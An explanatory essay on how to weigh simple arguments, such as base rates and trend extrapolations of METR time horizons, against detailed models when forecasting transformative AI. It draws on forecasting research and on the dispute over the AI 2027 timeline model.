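# Which simple arguments are reliable enough to include in a forecast about transformative AI

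## What a simple argument about AI timelines is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Some forecasters use a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. Others draw a line through past measurements and extend it, and a few groups run computer simulations of AI research with dozens of adjustable numbers.

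These methods often disagree, so a forecaster must decide which to count and how much weight to give each. *AI Timelines*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky from about 2021, compares several of them. A base rate gave a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2100, using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. A projection of long-run economic history pointed to "explosive" growth, meaning more than 30% a year, starting between 2043 and 2065. A detailed model of what it would cost to train an AI system as big as a human brain gave about 80% by 2100, and Karnofsky settled on about two-thirds.

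The base rate requires far less information than the brain model. Whether a forecast should include it alongside that model depends on what each one predicts and on what makes an argument simple.

### What the forecasts are about

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) also uses the agricultural revolution as a comparison. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. AGI is therefore defined by what it can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry also stresses this distinction.

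An *automated coder*, a narrower concept than either, is an AI system that fully automates an AI company's coding work. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, considers this milestone reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the human authors checked, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Years may separate these events. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100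 million users within two months), so the delay may be shorter for AI. Still, an argument about when an automated coder will arrive needs at least one more premise, about how long the remaining steps take, to be an argument about transformative AI.

Two forecasts from 2026 show how far apart the dates can be. In the August update, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that, if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, there is a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, asked instead about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more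 than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens.

Different people made these two forecasts under different conditions, so the difference in milestones cannot explain the whole gap. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The two milestones sound nearly alike, but their dates are 69 years apart, and some of that gap is probably an effect of wording.

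Forecasts that use the same word can also define it differently. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in roughly 2028 or 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, with no price ceiling or vote by a panel. Still, some of the two-decade gap between Hassabis and the panel is real disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they agree on definitions.

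### Forecasts as probabilities

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the years in which the milestone might arrive, usually with some probability left for "never". Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and 8% to 2031, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and never. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the total reaches 50%, falls in 2031.

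Readers easily confuse a forecast's mode with its median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected several newspapers that had compared the group's old mode with its new median. Such a comparison can make a forecaster appear to have moved to later dates when the distribution hasn't changed.

The late end of a distribution, its right tail, tends to be longer than the early end. In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project gave one reason: computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly the further out one looks, so the same uncertainty covers more years. Tails also affect how one should read a conditional median. The expert panel's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100 at all. Multiplying the panel's dates by the 80% chance of that gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065,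 which puts the unconditional median somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

Forecasters revise these probabilities as evidence comes in. The *prior* is the probability they assign before seeing a piece of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The revision is easiest to calculate in *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

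Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an automated coder will arrive by a certain year, so the prior odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. A new measurement then comes out that is three times as likely if the coder will arrive by that year as if it will not. The new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

The hard part is choosing the ratio, since the multiplication is trivial. For example, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project asked how strongly to weigh the fact that some researchers at AI companies expect AI research to be automated soon. The group reasoned that if nobody at those companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do think so must be evidence for it. They gave this evidence little weight because many other researchers expect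 longer timelines. One could add that AI companies probably employ some optimists whether or not the optimists are right, which would keep the ratio close to 1.

### Four meanings of "simple"

A *simple argument* derives a date or a probability from a few stated premises, and a reader can recompute it by hand. One example uses the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its survey in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the panel forecast when it would reach eight hours. Getting from 1.5 to 8 hours takes log₂(8 / 1.5), or about 2.4, doublings. That same month, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that METR's horizon had a *doubling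 time* of four months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in a little under ten months, in early 2027. The panel's median expert said 2030, and its median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2028.

People might call this calculation simple for four reasons, and the reasons do not always go together.

A simple argument about AI timelines has few parameters. Its only numbers are a starting value, a target and a doubling time. But it can still depend on a large premise. To forecast the automated coder this way, one has to assume that a company could do without its programmers once AI reaches some particular horizon. The AI Futures Project considers it unclear what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

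Having few premises also makes an argument more reliable, because an argument that needs all its premises fails if any one of them is false. Five independent premises that are each 90% likely are all true only 59% of the time. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is valuable even if that hypothesis is unlikely. Added detail makes a single story less likely to be true, but not necessarily a model, since a simulation that runs thousands of times with different inputs covers many stories, and an added component may only widen the range of dates.

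Some people, including the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, call a method simple if its users can understand it. A method's length is a poor guide to whether they can. A base-rate formula may fit on one line and still puzzle a reader who does not see why it treats each year of AI research as a failed trial. A patient reader can follow a well-documented simulation step by step, even without being able to recompute it.

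Finally, people sometimes call an argument "simple" when it is crude, meaning that the forecaster has left out available evidence. For example, Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and a crude forecast would extend that rate indefinitely. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown and uses a median of five to seven times a year for current growth. Its forecast is less crude but no more complicated, because its growth assumption is still a single number.

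### Inside and outside views

A *detailed model* represents the process behind AI progress with many linked parameters, usually by simulation. Such models often track *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company doubles its computation and halves the amount its software needs for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

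Both simple and detailed arguments can use either the *inside view* or the *outside view*. A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the particulars of the case and the mechanism at work. One who takes the outside view places the case in a *reference class*, a set of past cases, and uses their record to estimate the probability.

| | Outside view | Inside view |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | How often people have reached comparable research goals per year of trying, applied to AI | What it would cost to train a system as big as a human brain, and the year in which somebody can afford it |
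| **Detailed** | A statistical model of several hundred past technologies, with funding, staff and technical difficulty as variables | The AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI systems speed up AI research |

The statistical model in the lower left is hypothetical, while the other three have counterparts among published forecasts. Trend lines are hard to classify. The time-horizon calculation is an outside view if the forecaster trusts it because trends in technology usually continue, and an inside view if the forecaster trusts it because AI companies are adding computation at a known rate and more computation produces longer horizons. If the companies stopped adding computation, the second forecaster would have to abandon the trend at once, but the first might not notice a problem until the measurements fell below the trend.

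### What an argument can do in a forecast

An argument can set the prior. Karnofsky used his base rate in roughly this way. He listed it among "angles on the burden of proof", apart from the estimates of when transformative AI will come, and concluded from it that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI arrived soon. An argument that leaves out most of the evidence can still set a good prior, because the forecaster adds that evidence afterwards.

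A simple argument can also bound the date. METR studied how much faster programmers work with AI assistance and found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in the study, and his own estimate is 2. If the speed-up grows at a known rate toward a known target, the lowest plausible starting value gives the latest plausible date for reaching it. This bound depends on having the right growth rate and target, but it doesn't require knowing today's true speed-up.

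An argument can also move an existing estimate. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and this change, together with other evidence, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. To justify an update, an argument has to contain something that the earlier estimate didn't take into account. A forecaster who set the prior by extending a trend cannot then count the same trend as new evidence.

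The choice of role can change the result a great deal. A forecaster who treats the 20% and 80% figures for transformative AI by 2100 as rival estimates of equal merit might average them and get 50%. A forecaster who treats the 20% as a prior has to ask how strong the other evidence is. Moving from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 0.25 to 4. That takes a likelihood ratio of 16, meaning that the evidence about brains, training costs and computing power must be 16 times as probable if transformative AI arrives by 2100 as it is if it does not. Karnofsky's two-thirds would take a ratio of 8, though he did not present his reasoning in this form.

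## When simple forecasting methods beat detailed ones

Forecasters usually add detail to a model to make it more realistic. The detail may correct a systematic error, but it also gives them more numbers to estimate, each of which could be wrong. A detailed method is more accurate than a simple one only if the correction removes more error than the new estimates add.

### Bias, variance and noise

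Statisticians describe this trade-off with an equation. Let Y be the quantity that someone wants to forecast, and write it as Y = f + ε. Here f is the part that a perfect method would get right, and ε is *noise*, random variation with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A real method produces a forecast F from a limited sample of data, and a different sample would have produced a different F. If m is the average of F over all the samples that might have turned up, the error is

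Y − F = (f − m) + (m − F) + ε

To get the expected squared error, square both sides and take the average. The cross terms drop out, because m − F and ε both average zero and the noise in the future outcome is independent of the data behind the forecast. This leaves

expected squared error = (f − m)² + variance of F + σ²

The gap f − m is the method's *bias*, the amount by which it misses on average. The *variance* of F measures how much the forecast changes from one sample to another. No method can reduce σ².

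Suppose a simple method dates the arrival of some technology 2 years too late on average, and its forecasts have a spread (standard deviation) of 3 years. Ignoring randomness in the arrival date itself, its root-mean-square error is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 years. A detailed method has a bias of only half a year but a spread of 6 years, so its error is √(0.5² + 6²), or 6.0 years. The detailed method's average forecast is much closer to the truth, but its typical error is two-thirds larger. The detailed method would have the smaller error if better data cut its spread below about 3.6 years, or if the simple method's bias were more than 5.2 years.

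The spread in this example is different from the width of a forecaster's published range. A simulation could give a thirty-year range and still have a stable median, while an extrapolation that gives a single date could move by a decade when someone replaces one data point.

### Overfitting

A method *overfits* when it treats the noise in its data as part of the pattern. Suppose ten yearly measurements rise roughly in a line. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and misses most of the points slightly. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten, so it passes through every point exactly, but it usually shoots far up or down soon after the last point.

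In ordinary least-squares regression, estimating p parameters from n observations adds an average variance of σ²p/n to the predictions at the data points, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With ten observations, two parameters add 0.2σ² and eight add 0.8σ². Forecasts extrapolate beyond the range of the data, where the added variance is larger.

Forecasters can also overfit by trying many models and keeping the one that scored best, since the best score is partly luck. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They used survey data on American children from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions and household income. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, selected the best on one part of the data,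 and compared its score on another part with that of a regression on the single feature most closely related to the outcome.

The selected models explained a median of 3% of the variation, only about one percentage point more than the one-feature regression. For 31% of the outcomes the regression did better, even though the selection procedure could have chosen it. With about 2,100 families in the sample, chance often led the procedure to choose a worse model. For the teenagers' height, the complex procedure explained 62% of the variation and the one-feature regression explained 33%, but the simple model also reached 62% when the researchers added a second feature by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9.

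### Multiplying uncertain factors

Many detailed forecasts multiply several estimates. Suppose there are k estimates with independent errors, and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of s. The logarithm of the product is the sum of these logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of s√k. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, a product of four is uncertain by a factor of 4 and a product of nine by a factor of 8.

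If the estimates all err in the same direction for the same reason, the errors don't offset one another, and nine factors give a combined uncertainty of a factor of 2⁹, or 512. If the computation available for AI doubles every year, an eightfold error in the amount needed moves the forecast by three years, and a 512-fold error moves it by nine.

Guessing the product directly doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the guess still includes implicit guesses about every factor. Multiplying the factors is less accurate than estimating the product directly when the direct estimate would have an error smaller than s√k, for instance because the product has a long and steady record.

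### Green and Armstrong's case for simplicity

How often the extra variance outweighs the reduction in bias is an empirical question. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) found 32 published papers that tested simple and complex methods on the same problem, with 97 comparisons in total. The simple method was more accurate or about as accurate in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complex methods had 27% more error on average.

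They count a method as simple if its users can understand it, regardless of how many variables it has. One of their examples is a model of American presidential elections that gave equal weight to all 27 variables from nine established regression models. Its error was 48% lower than the typical model's and 29% lower than the best model's. It had more variables than any of the nine, but its variance in the equation was low because nobody had to estimate weights from a small number of past elections.

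Another of their examples is closer to the usual idea of simplicity. Researchers used 34 earlier observations to forecast the television audiences for 12 sporting events. A regression with one explanatory variable had 37% less error than two regressions with more variables.

Green and Armstrong found these studies by searching online, following up references and writing to researchers, whom they asked particularly for cases in which complexity had helped. They also circulated a draft and asked for contrary evidence. Most of the studies that people proposed in reply equated complexity with the number of variables, so Green and Armstrong excluded them under their definition. Excluding them was consistent, but it means the review does not resolve the objection of critics who care about the number of variables.

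There are other reasons to treat the 27% with care. Green and Armstrong themselves rated the complexity of the methods, although their definition depends on what users understand. They published the ratings so that others could check them. They counted averaging several forecasts as simple, but two contributors to the same journal issue disagreed. They also counted ties in favor of simplicity. Two researchers disagreed with how the review analyzed the results of their paper on neural networks, and Green and Armstrong posted the researchers' statement online. Green and Armstrong call their estimates crude and do not claim that the review is comprehensive.

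The paper concludes that forecasting procedures should *always* be simple enough for users to understand, which is a much stronger claim than those caveats allow. The studies show that elaborate statistical methods often fail on small, noisy data sets from business and politics, but they don't establish a fixed penalty for complexity that forecasters could apply to other subjects.

### The M competitions

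The M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started, test methods on data the entrants have not seen. Simple methods did best in the early rounds but lost in the later ones.

| Competition | Data series | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M (1982) | 1,001 | Simple methods had 34% less error than complex ones |
| M2 (1993) | 29 | Simple methods had 27% less error |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Simple methods had about 1% less error |
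| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | The winner, a hybrid, had close to 10% less error than an average of simple methods |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | The winner, a machine-learning method, had 22.4% less error than exponential smoothing |

The first three results in the table are Green and Armstrong's calculations, which compare the average simple method with the average complex one. The last two compare the best entry with a benchmark. The table probably exaggerates how far complex methods have advanced, because the averages include badly designed methods and the best of thousands of entries did well partly by luck.

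*A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the winning M4 entry, which combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a decades-old technique that gives recent observations more weight than older ones. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory and practice of forecasting*, all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the average of simple methods, and only one of them beat a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change.

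Machine learning then won M5 outright. The task was to forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart, the American retailer, and entrants also had data on prices, promotions and special events. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) contrasted this result with Green and Armstrong's claim that complexity harms accuracy whatever the method. They asked 73 forecasting experts why machine learning had won. Only 17 replied, and their most common explanation was the data set. Some also pointed to *cross-learning*, in which one model learns from thousands of related series. Cross-learning can reduce overfitting, because a model with many parameters can still have a low ratio p/n if it estimates them from all of Walmart's products together.

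Most M5 entrants, however, did not benefit from complexity. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) reported in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that only 415 of 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat exponential smoothing. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten it but chose a different one as their final entry, probably because their own tests were misleading.

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, suggested using the 7.5% as a very rough prior for a new method's chance of beating the benchmark. He also found that the winning entry beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the individual series. But he thought Walmart was an easy case for simple methods because it runs few promotions. A model that accounts for promotions should have a larger advantage at a retailer that runs many.

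### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly concerned *foundation models* for time series, which are large neural networks trained on many data sets and then applied to a new series without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that these models often had lower errors than ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own recent values and forecast errors. They were also better calibrated, meaning that their stated ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should.

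Developers may have trained time-series foundation models on some of the data used to test them. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) cite a count showing that only about 6% of 401 evaluation data sets had never appeared in any such model's training data. They therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes and used them to compare Google's TimesFM-3, which has about 330 million parameters, with classical methods.

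Neither the trained models nor the classical methods were more accurate overall. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario, whereas each classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one scenario. With four or more years of monthly data on a strongly seasonal process, ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. On 101 real economic series from after the period covered by the models' documented training data, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the trained models and the classical methods.

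Researchers generated seasonal series from an exponential-smoothing process and gave exponential-smoothing software two years of monthly data. The software's forecasts had 2.7 times the error of a rule that repeats last year's value for the same month. The software could use the right kind of model, but two years of data were too few for it to fit a seasonal pattern, so it chose a version without one. On other short series, ARIMA software that had to choose its model's structure had 10–14% more error than a version that already knew the true structure. A detailed model can therefore describe a process correctly and still forecast it badly when there is too little data to estimate it.

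TimesFM-3 has hundreds of millions of parameters but forecasts short series well, so this problem does not depend on the number of parameters as such. The reason may be that it estimates none of them from the new series, though the researchers caution that their study cannot explain its behavior. There is less support for using language models as numerical forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports limited evidence that adding them improves on dedicated numerical methods.

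### Conditions that favor each side

The amount of relevant data matters most. A detailed method needs many observations for each number it estimates, from the series itself or from similar ones. The M4 and M5 winners had tens of thousands of series to learn from. The television forecasters had 34 observations, and one variable was enough.

The stability of the process is harder to assess, because change can hurt both simple and detailed methods. Detailed patterns go out of date when the process changes, which favors methods that rely on few of them. But a simple trend will also fail if growth slows or speeds up. Ebrahim and colleagues included a process that grows quickly and then levels off, and a straight line fitted to it overshoots. A model that represents the cause of the change can do better if the forecaster knows the cause and roughly when it will take effect. Training a model on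 other series does not guarantee that it will forecast such a change correctly. In a longer-range version of the test, all three foundation models that the researchers ran forecast a decline after the series had leveled off, but it stayed flat.

Detailed methods benefit from frequent feedback because forecasters can find and discard the versions that don't work. The M5 teams could submit up to five forecasts a day and see their scores during the first phase, and many still picked the wrong entry. When forecasters rarely see outcomes, little stops them from adding parts that merely sound plausible. Green and Armstrong also point out that a forecaster can easily adjust a complex method until it supports what a client already plans to do.

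### An event that happens once

There is very little of this evidence for transformative AI. It has not arrived, so nobody can compare any method's predicted date with the real one. There also aren't thousands of similar transitions for a model to learn from. The competitions mostly tested forecasts between a few weeks and 18 months ahead, while AI timelines often cover decades. Neither Green and Armstrong's 27% nor the M5 winner's 22.4% measures how accurate a forecast of transformative AI will be.

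The equation still applies, but the forecaster can estimate only the variance, by rebuilding the forecast with other reasonable inputs and seeing how far the date moves. The bias remains unknown until the event happens. This can make simple arguments look better than they are, because their main weakness is bias, while detailed models suffer mainly from variance. In the earlier example, the simple method is better only if its bias is below 5.2 years. Someone who expects AI to greatly accelerate AI research could well think that a plain trend line is off by more than that.

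Simple arguments can also have more variance than they seem to. A base rate uses only one or two numbers, but it depends on which reference class the forecaster chose, and a trend line depends on its starting year. The spread of a simple method should include the dates that other sensible forecasters would get from the same method with different choices.

Forecasters can check some of a detailed model's intermediate steps, because measurements of AI companies' spending, revenue and benchmark scores come out regularly. These checks can expose a bad component, but they provide much less evidence about the last step, from a measurable ability to an effect on the whole economy. Models of how AI might automate AI research range from 8 parameters to 33, and no outcome yet shows which predicts the final date more accurately.

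### Dividing a forecast into parts

When there are no past cases, forecasters often *decompose* the question by dividing it into parts and estimating each one. This adds detail but can improve accuracy. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) describes a study in which seven teams of experts forecast how long projects would take. Their errors were 49% smaller when they estimated the parts and added them up than when they estimated the total directly.

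Estimating the parts of a quantity and multiplying them also improved accuracy in three experiments. People answered 31 questions about quantities they were very unsure of, such as the number of pieces of mail the U.S. Postal Service handles in a year, and this method reduced the median error ratio by 36%, 50% and 67%. These results are compatible with the rule that errors grow with √k, because the direct guesses were even less accurate. Armstrong and colleagues found no study in which decomposition or any of their other guidelines reduced accuracy, though this may partly reflect how they searched. They accept that forecasters sometimes know too little about the parts to use decomposition.

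Breaking a forecast into parts also lets other people find mistakes in specific parts, which they can't do when given only a single overall probability. If a forecast of transformative AI assumes that computing power will keep growing at today's rate, a reader can dispute that assumption without rejecting the rest.

The risk is greatest when the parts are stages that must all happen. Suppose a forecaster lists six conditions for transformative AI by some year, gives each an 80% chance and multiplies them to get 26%. Such a low figure often results from what forecasters call the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier stages have happened, and the later stages are usually more likely if the first one has. If the first stage has an 80% chance and each later stage has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the product is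 47%.

People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and the resulting error compounds over several stages. Six stages that are each 99% likely have a joint probability of 94%, but a forecaster who cautiously writes down 90% for each gets 53%. The list may also leave out other routes to the same result. If there is a 15% chance of reaching that result when the listed route fails, the 47% in the example becomes 55%.

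The same habit can make a forecast too high. A forecaster who imagines six independent ways for transformative AI to arrive early, and gives each a 10% chance because it seems rash to go lower, ends up with a 47% chance that at least one of them happens. If the true figure for each is 2%, the combined chance should be 11%. One safeguard is to estimate the overall probability directly before multiplying, then find which stage accounts for the difference.

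## Tests an argument should pass before it counts

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky discusses the *burden of proof* and rejects the idea that a claim as wild as transformative AI this century needs exceptionally good arguments. Many people react that way at first, and so did he, until he worked out what the reaction was based on. If this reaction is right, hardly any simple argument could count, since a base rate or a trend line is rarely that strong by itself.

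### The burden of proof

Karnofsky assumes that a claim isn't unlikely merely because it sounds wild. People who dismiss such a claim without finding a flaw in it usually have a reference class in mind. For example, a founder may argue well that her startup will become the next Google, but almost no startups become that successful. The reference class gives a prior, and the burden of proof is the likelihood ratio needed to raise that prior to the probability being claimed.

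The least favorable reference class applies to a stronger claim, that this is the most important century in history because AI will displace humans as the main force in world events and could found a civilization that lasts billions of years. Karnofsky gives this claim a 15–30% chance of being true. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

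Karnofsky replies that people alive today are not in a random century. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and explored the solar system. If it has a 10% chance of starting to spread across the galaxy within the next 100 centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when that spread begins. He admits that this still leaves him about a hundredfold short. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176.

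The burden of proof is much lighter for transformative AI itself. The table compares his probabilities with the base rate he uses. The ratios are approximate because that base rate is strictly for AGI.

| By | Base rate | Karnofsky's probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

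The base rate is itself uncertain, with a range of 5–35% for 2100. Starting from 5%, the ratio would have to be 38.

The best objection comes from economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, and Karnofsky thinks AI of this kind could raise that to 100% a year or more. If such a change were close, growth should already be speeding up, but when he wrote, it was stagnating in the most developed economies. He finds the objection reasonable, especially against dates up to 2036. He replies that growth accelerated over most of history, so the last two centuries may be a pause. But researchers dispute whether the old data show a sustained acceleration, and the projection he relies on fits the industrial revolution poorly. The objection therefore still has force against early dates, and someone who argues for 2030 needs stronger evidence than someone who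 argues for 2090.

So a simple argument doesn't have to be exceptionally strong, but it does have to carry some information about the date. Six tests help to decide whether it does:

1. The argument states how its number leads to a date.
2. Arbitrary changes of unit or start date leave the answer the same.
3. The answer moves when the evidence moves.
4. The method works on earlier data or on other technologies.
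5. The answer tolerates plausible changes in the inputs.
6. The argument adds information that the forecast has not already counted.

This list combines points from several writers, none of whom proposes all six tests. Many of the points come from a dispute over the model behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

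### From the number to the date

Simple arguments usually begin with something measurable, such as METR's time horizon, and need a premise that connects it to the milestone. In the simpler of *AI 2027*'s two methods, the forecasters extrapolated the horizon at 80% success until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months of work would be enough, while Eli Lifland chose ten years. Those thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, or almost four years at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) plots both on METR's trend and gets 2031 and 2035, a difference that comes entirely from the connecting premise because the data and trend are the same.

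David Mathers, commenting under the critique, thought it was even more uncertain whether a year-long horizon would mean that transformative AI was near or possibly still 20 years away. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, cited an article by Anson Ho with three reasons AI systems with long horizons may automate less work than people expect: horizons differ greatly between fields, they shrink when users demand higher reliability, and real jobs combine tasks that are hard to separate.

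An argument about what happens in the limit can be sound and still not help a forecaster choose between 2035 and 2135. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be dangerous and that continued progress would eventually produce one, but he objects when people use this to justify specific dangers in the near future.

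### Units and start dates

Suppose a forecaster knows only that some quantity doubles every 4 to 12 months, and that it has to double six times. If she treats every doubling time in that range as equally likely, her median is 8 months per doubling, or 48 months in total. She could also describe the same range as one to three doublings a year. If she treats every rate in that range as equally likely, her median is two doublings a year, and the six doublings take 36 months. The two forecasts differ by a year even though they use the same information.

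The choice of start date causes the same problem. Karnofsky considers how the base rate changes if people began trying to build AGI in 1956, or if they had implicitly been trying since civilization began. In calendar time, the 15 years from 2021 to 2036 are 19% of the period from 1956 to 2036, but only 0.15% of a period that began 10,000 years ago. The start date matters much less if the forecaster measures effort by researchers' time or computation, because so much of both is recent or still to come. Karnofsky counts this in the base rate's favor, but it also shows that forecasters need to justify their measure of effort.

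Some start dates are justified. If AI companies began training their systems differently in 2024, a forecaster has a reason to fit the trend from 2024 onward. She should be able to give that reason without mentioning the forecast date that results.

### Answers that respond to evidence

A Reddit user tested *AI 2027*'s simpler method by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at the model's initial rate of 4.5 months each. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. In many runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months.

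The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve by arguing that doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, so anyone who assumes today's AI is weaker should also assume a longer current doubling time. The reply is fair because the two inputs belong together. It also means that the date in those runs depended mainly on the doubling time and how quickly it shrank, and only slightly on the current horizon. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, recommends experimenting this way with models in general, by changing the inputs until the model gives a stupid answer and then finding out why.

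Suppose a method gives 2026 however capable AI is today. The probability of getting that answer is 1 whether the superhuman coder is near or a century away, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior odds stay the same. If the probability were 95% when the coder is near and 90% when it is a century away, the ratio would be 1.06, enough to raise a forecaster's probability that it is near from 20% to 21%.

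The same reasoning rules out some arguments against early dates. Most people who believe their cause has enormous stakes are wrong, but someone could use this fact to dismiss a forecast of transformative AI in any year, including the year before it arrived. Karnofsky distrusts this argument because it would reliably mislead the people who do live in the most important century. A general observation like this can help set a prior, but a forecaster who has already used it that way cannot use it again to lower the forecast.

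Readers can't always tell which evidence a forecast responds to. The other *AI 2027* method began by fitting a curve to past scores on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks. The curve projected that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal found that the simulation instead used date ranges the forecasters had set by judgment. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had informed his judgment and that he favors such adjustments. They may well improve a forecast, but readers then can't tell how far the date would have moved if the scores had been different.

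### Earlier data and other technologies

Running the *AI 2027* simulation backward to 2022 let titotal expose a mistake in it before 2027. The result implied that AI research in 2022 moved at about 0.6 times its normal speed, but the forecasters believed that AI tools had made research slightly faster, if anything. The AI Futures Project traced the discrepancy to a bug, and fixing it made the median date nine months later.

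Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fit about equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them was close to 1. But one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

A year of new measurements may not settle whether a trend is exponential or faster. In January 2026, titotal wrote that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year and that *AI 2027*'s faster curve had not. By April, though, Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time. The AI Futures Project points out that if a trend has sped up, a good forecast of the future will fit the distant past badly. This is a reasonable excuse for a poor fit when the forecaster can name what changed and when.

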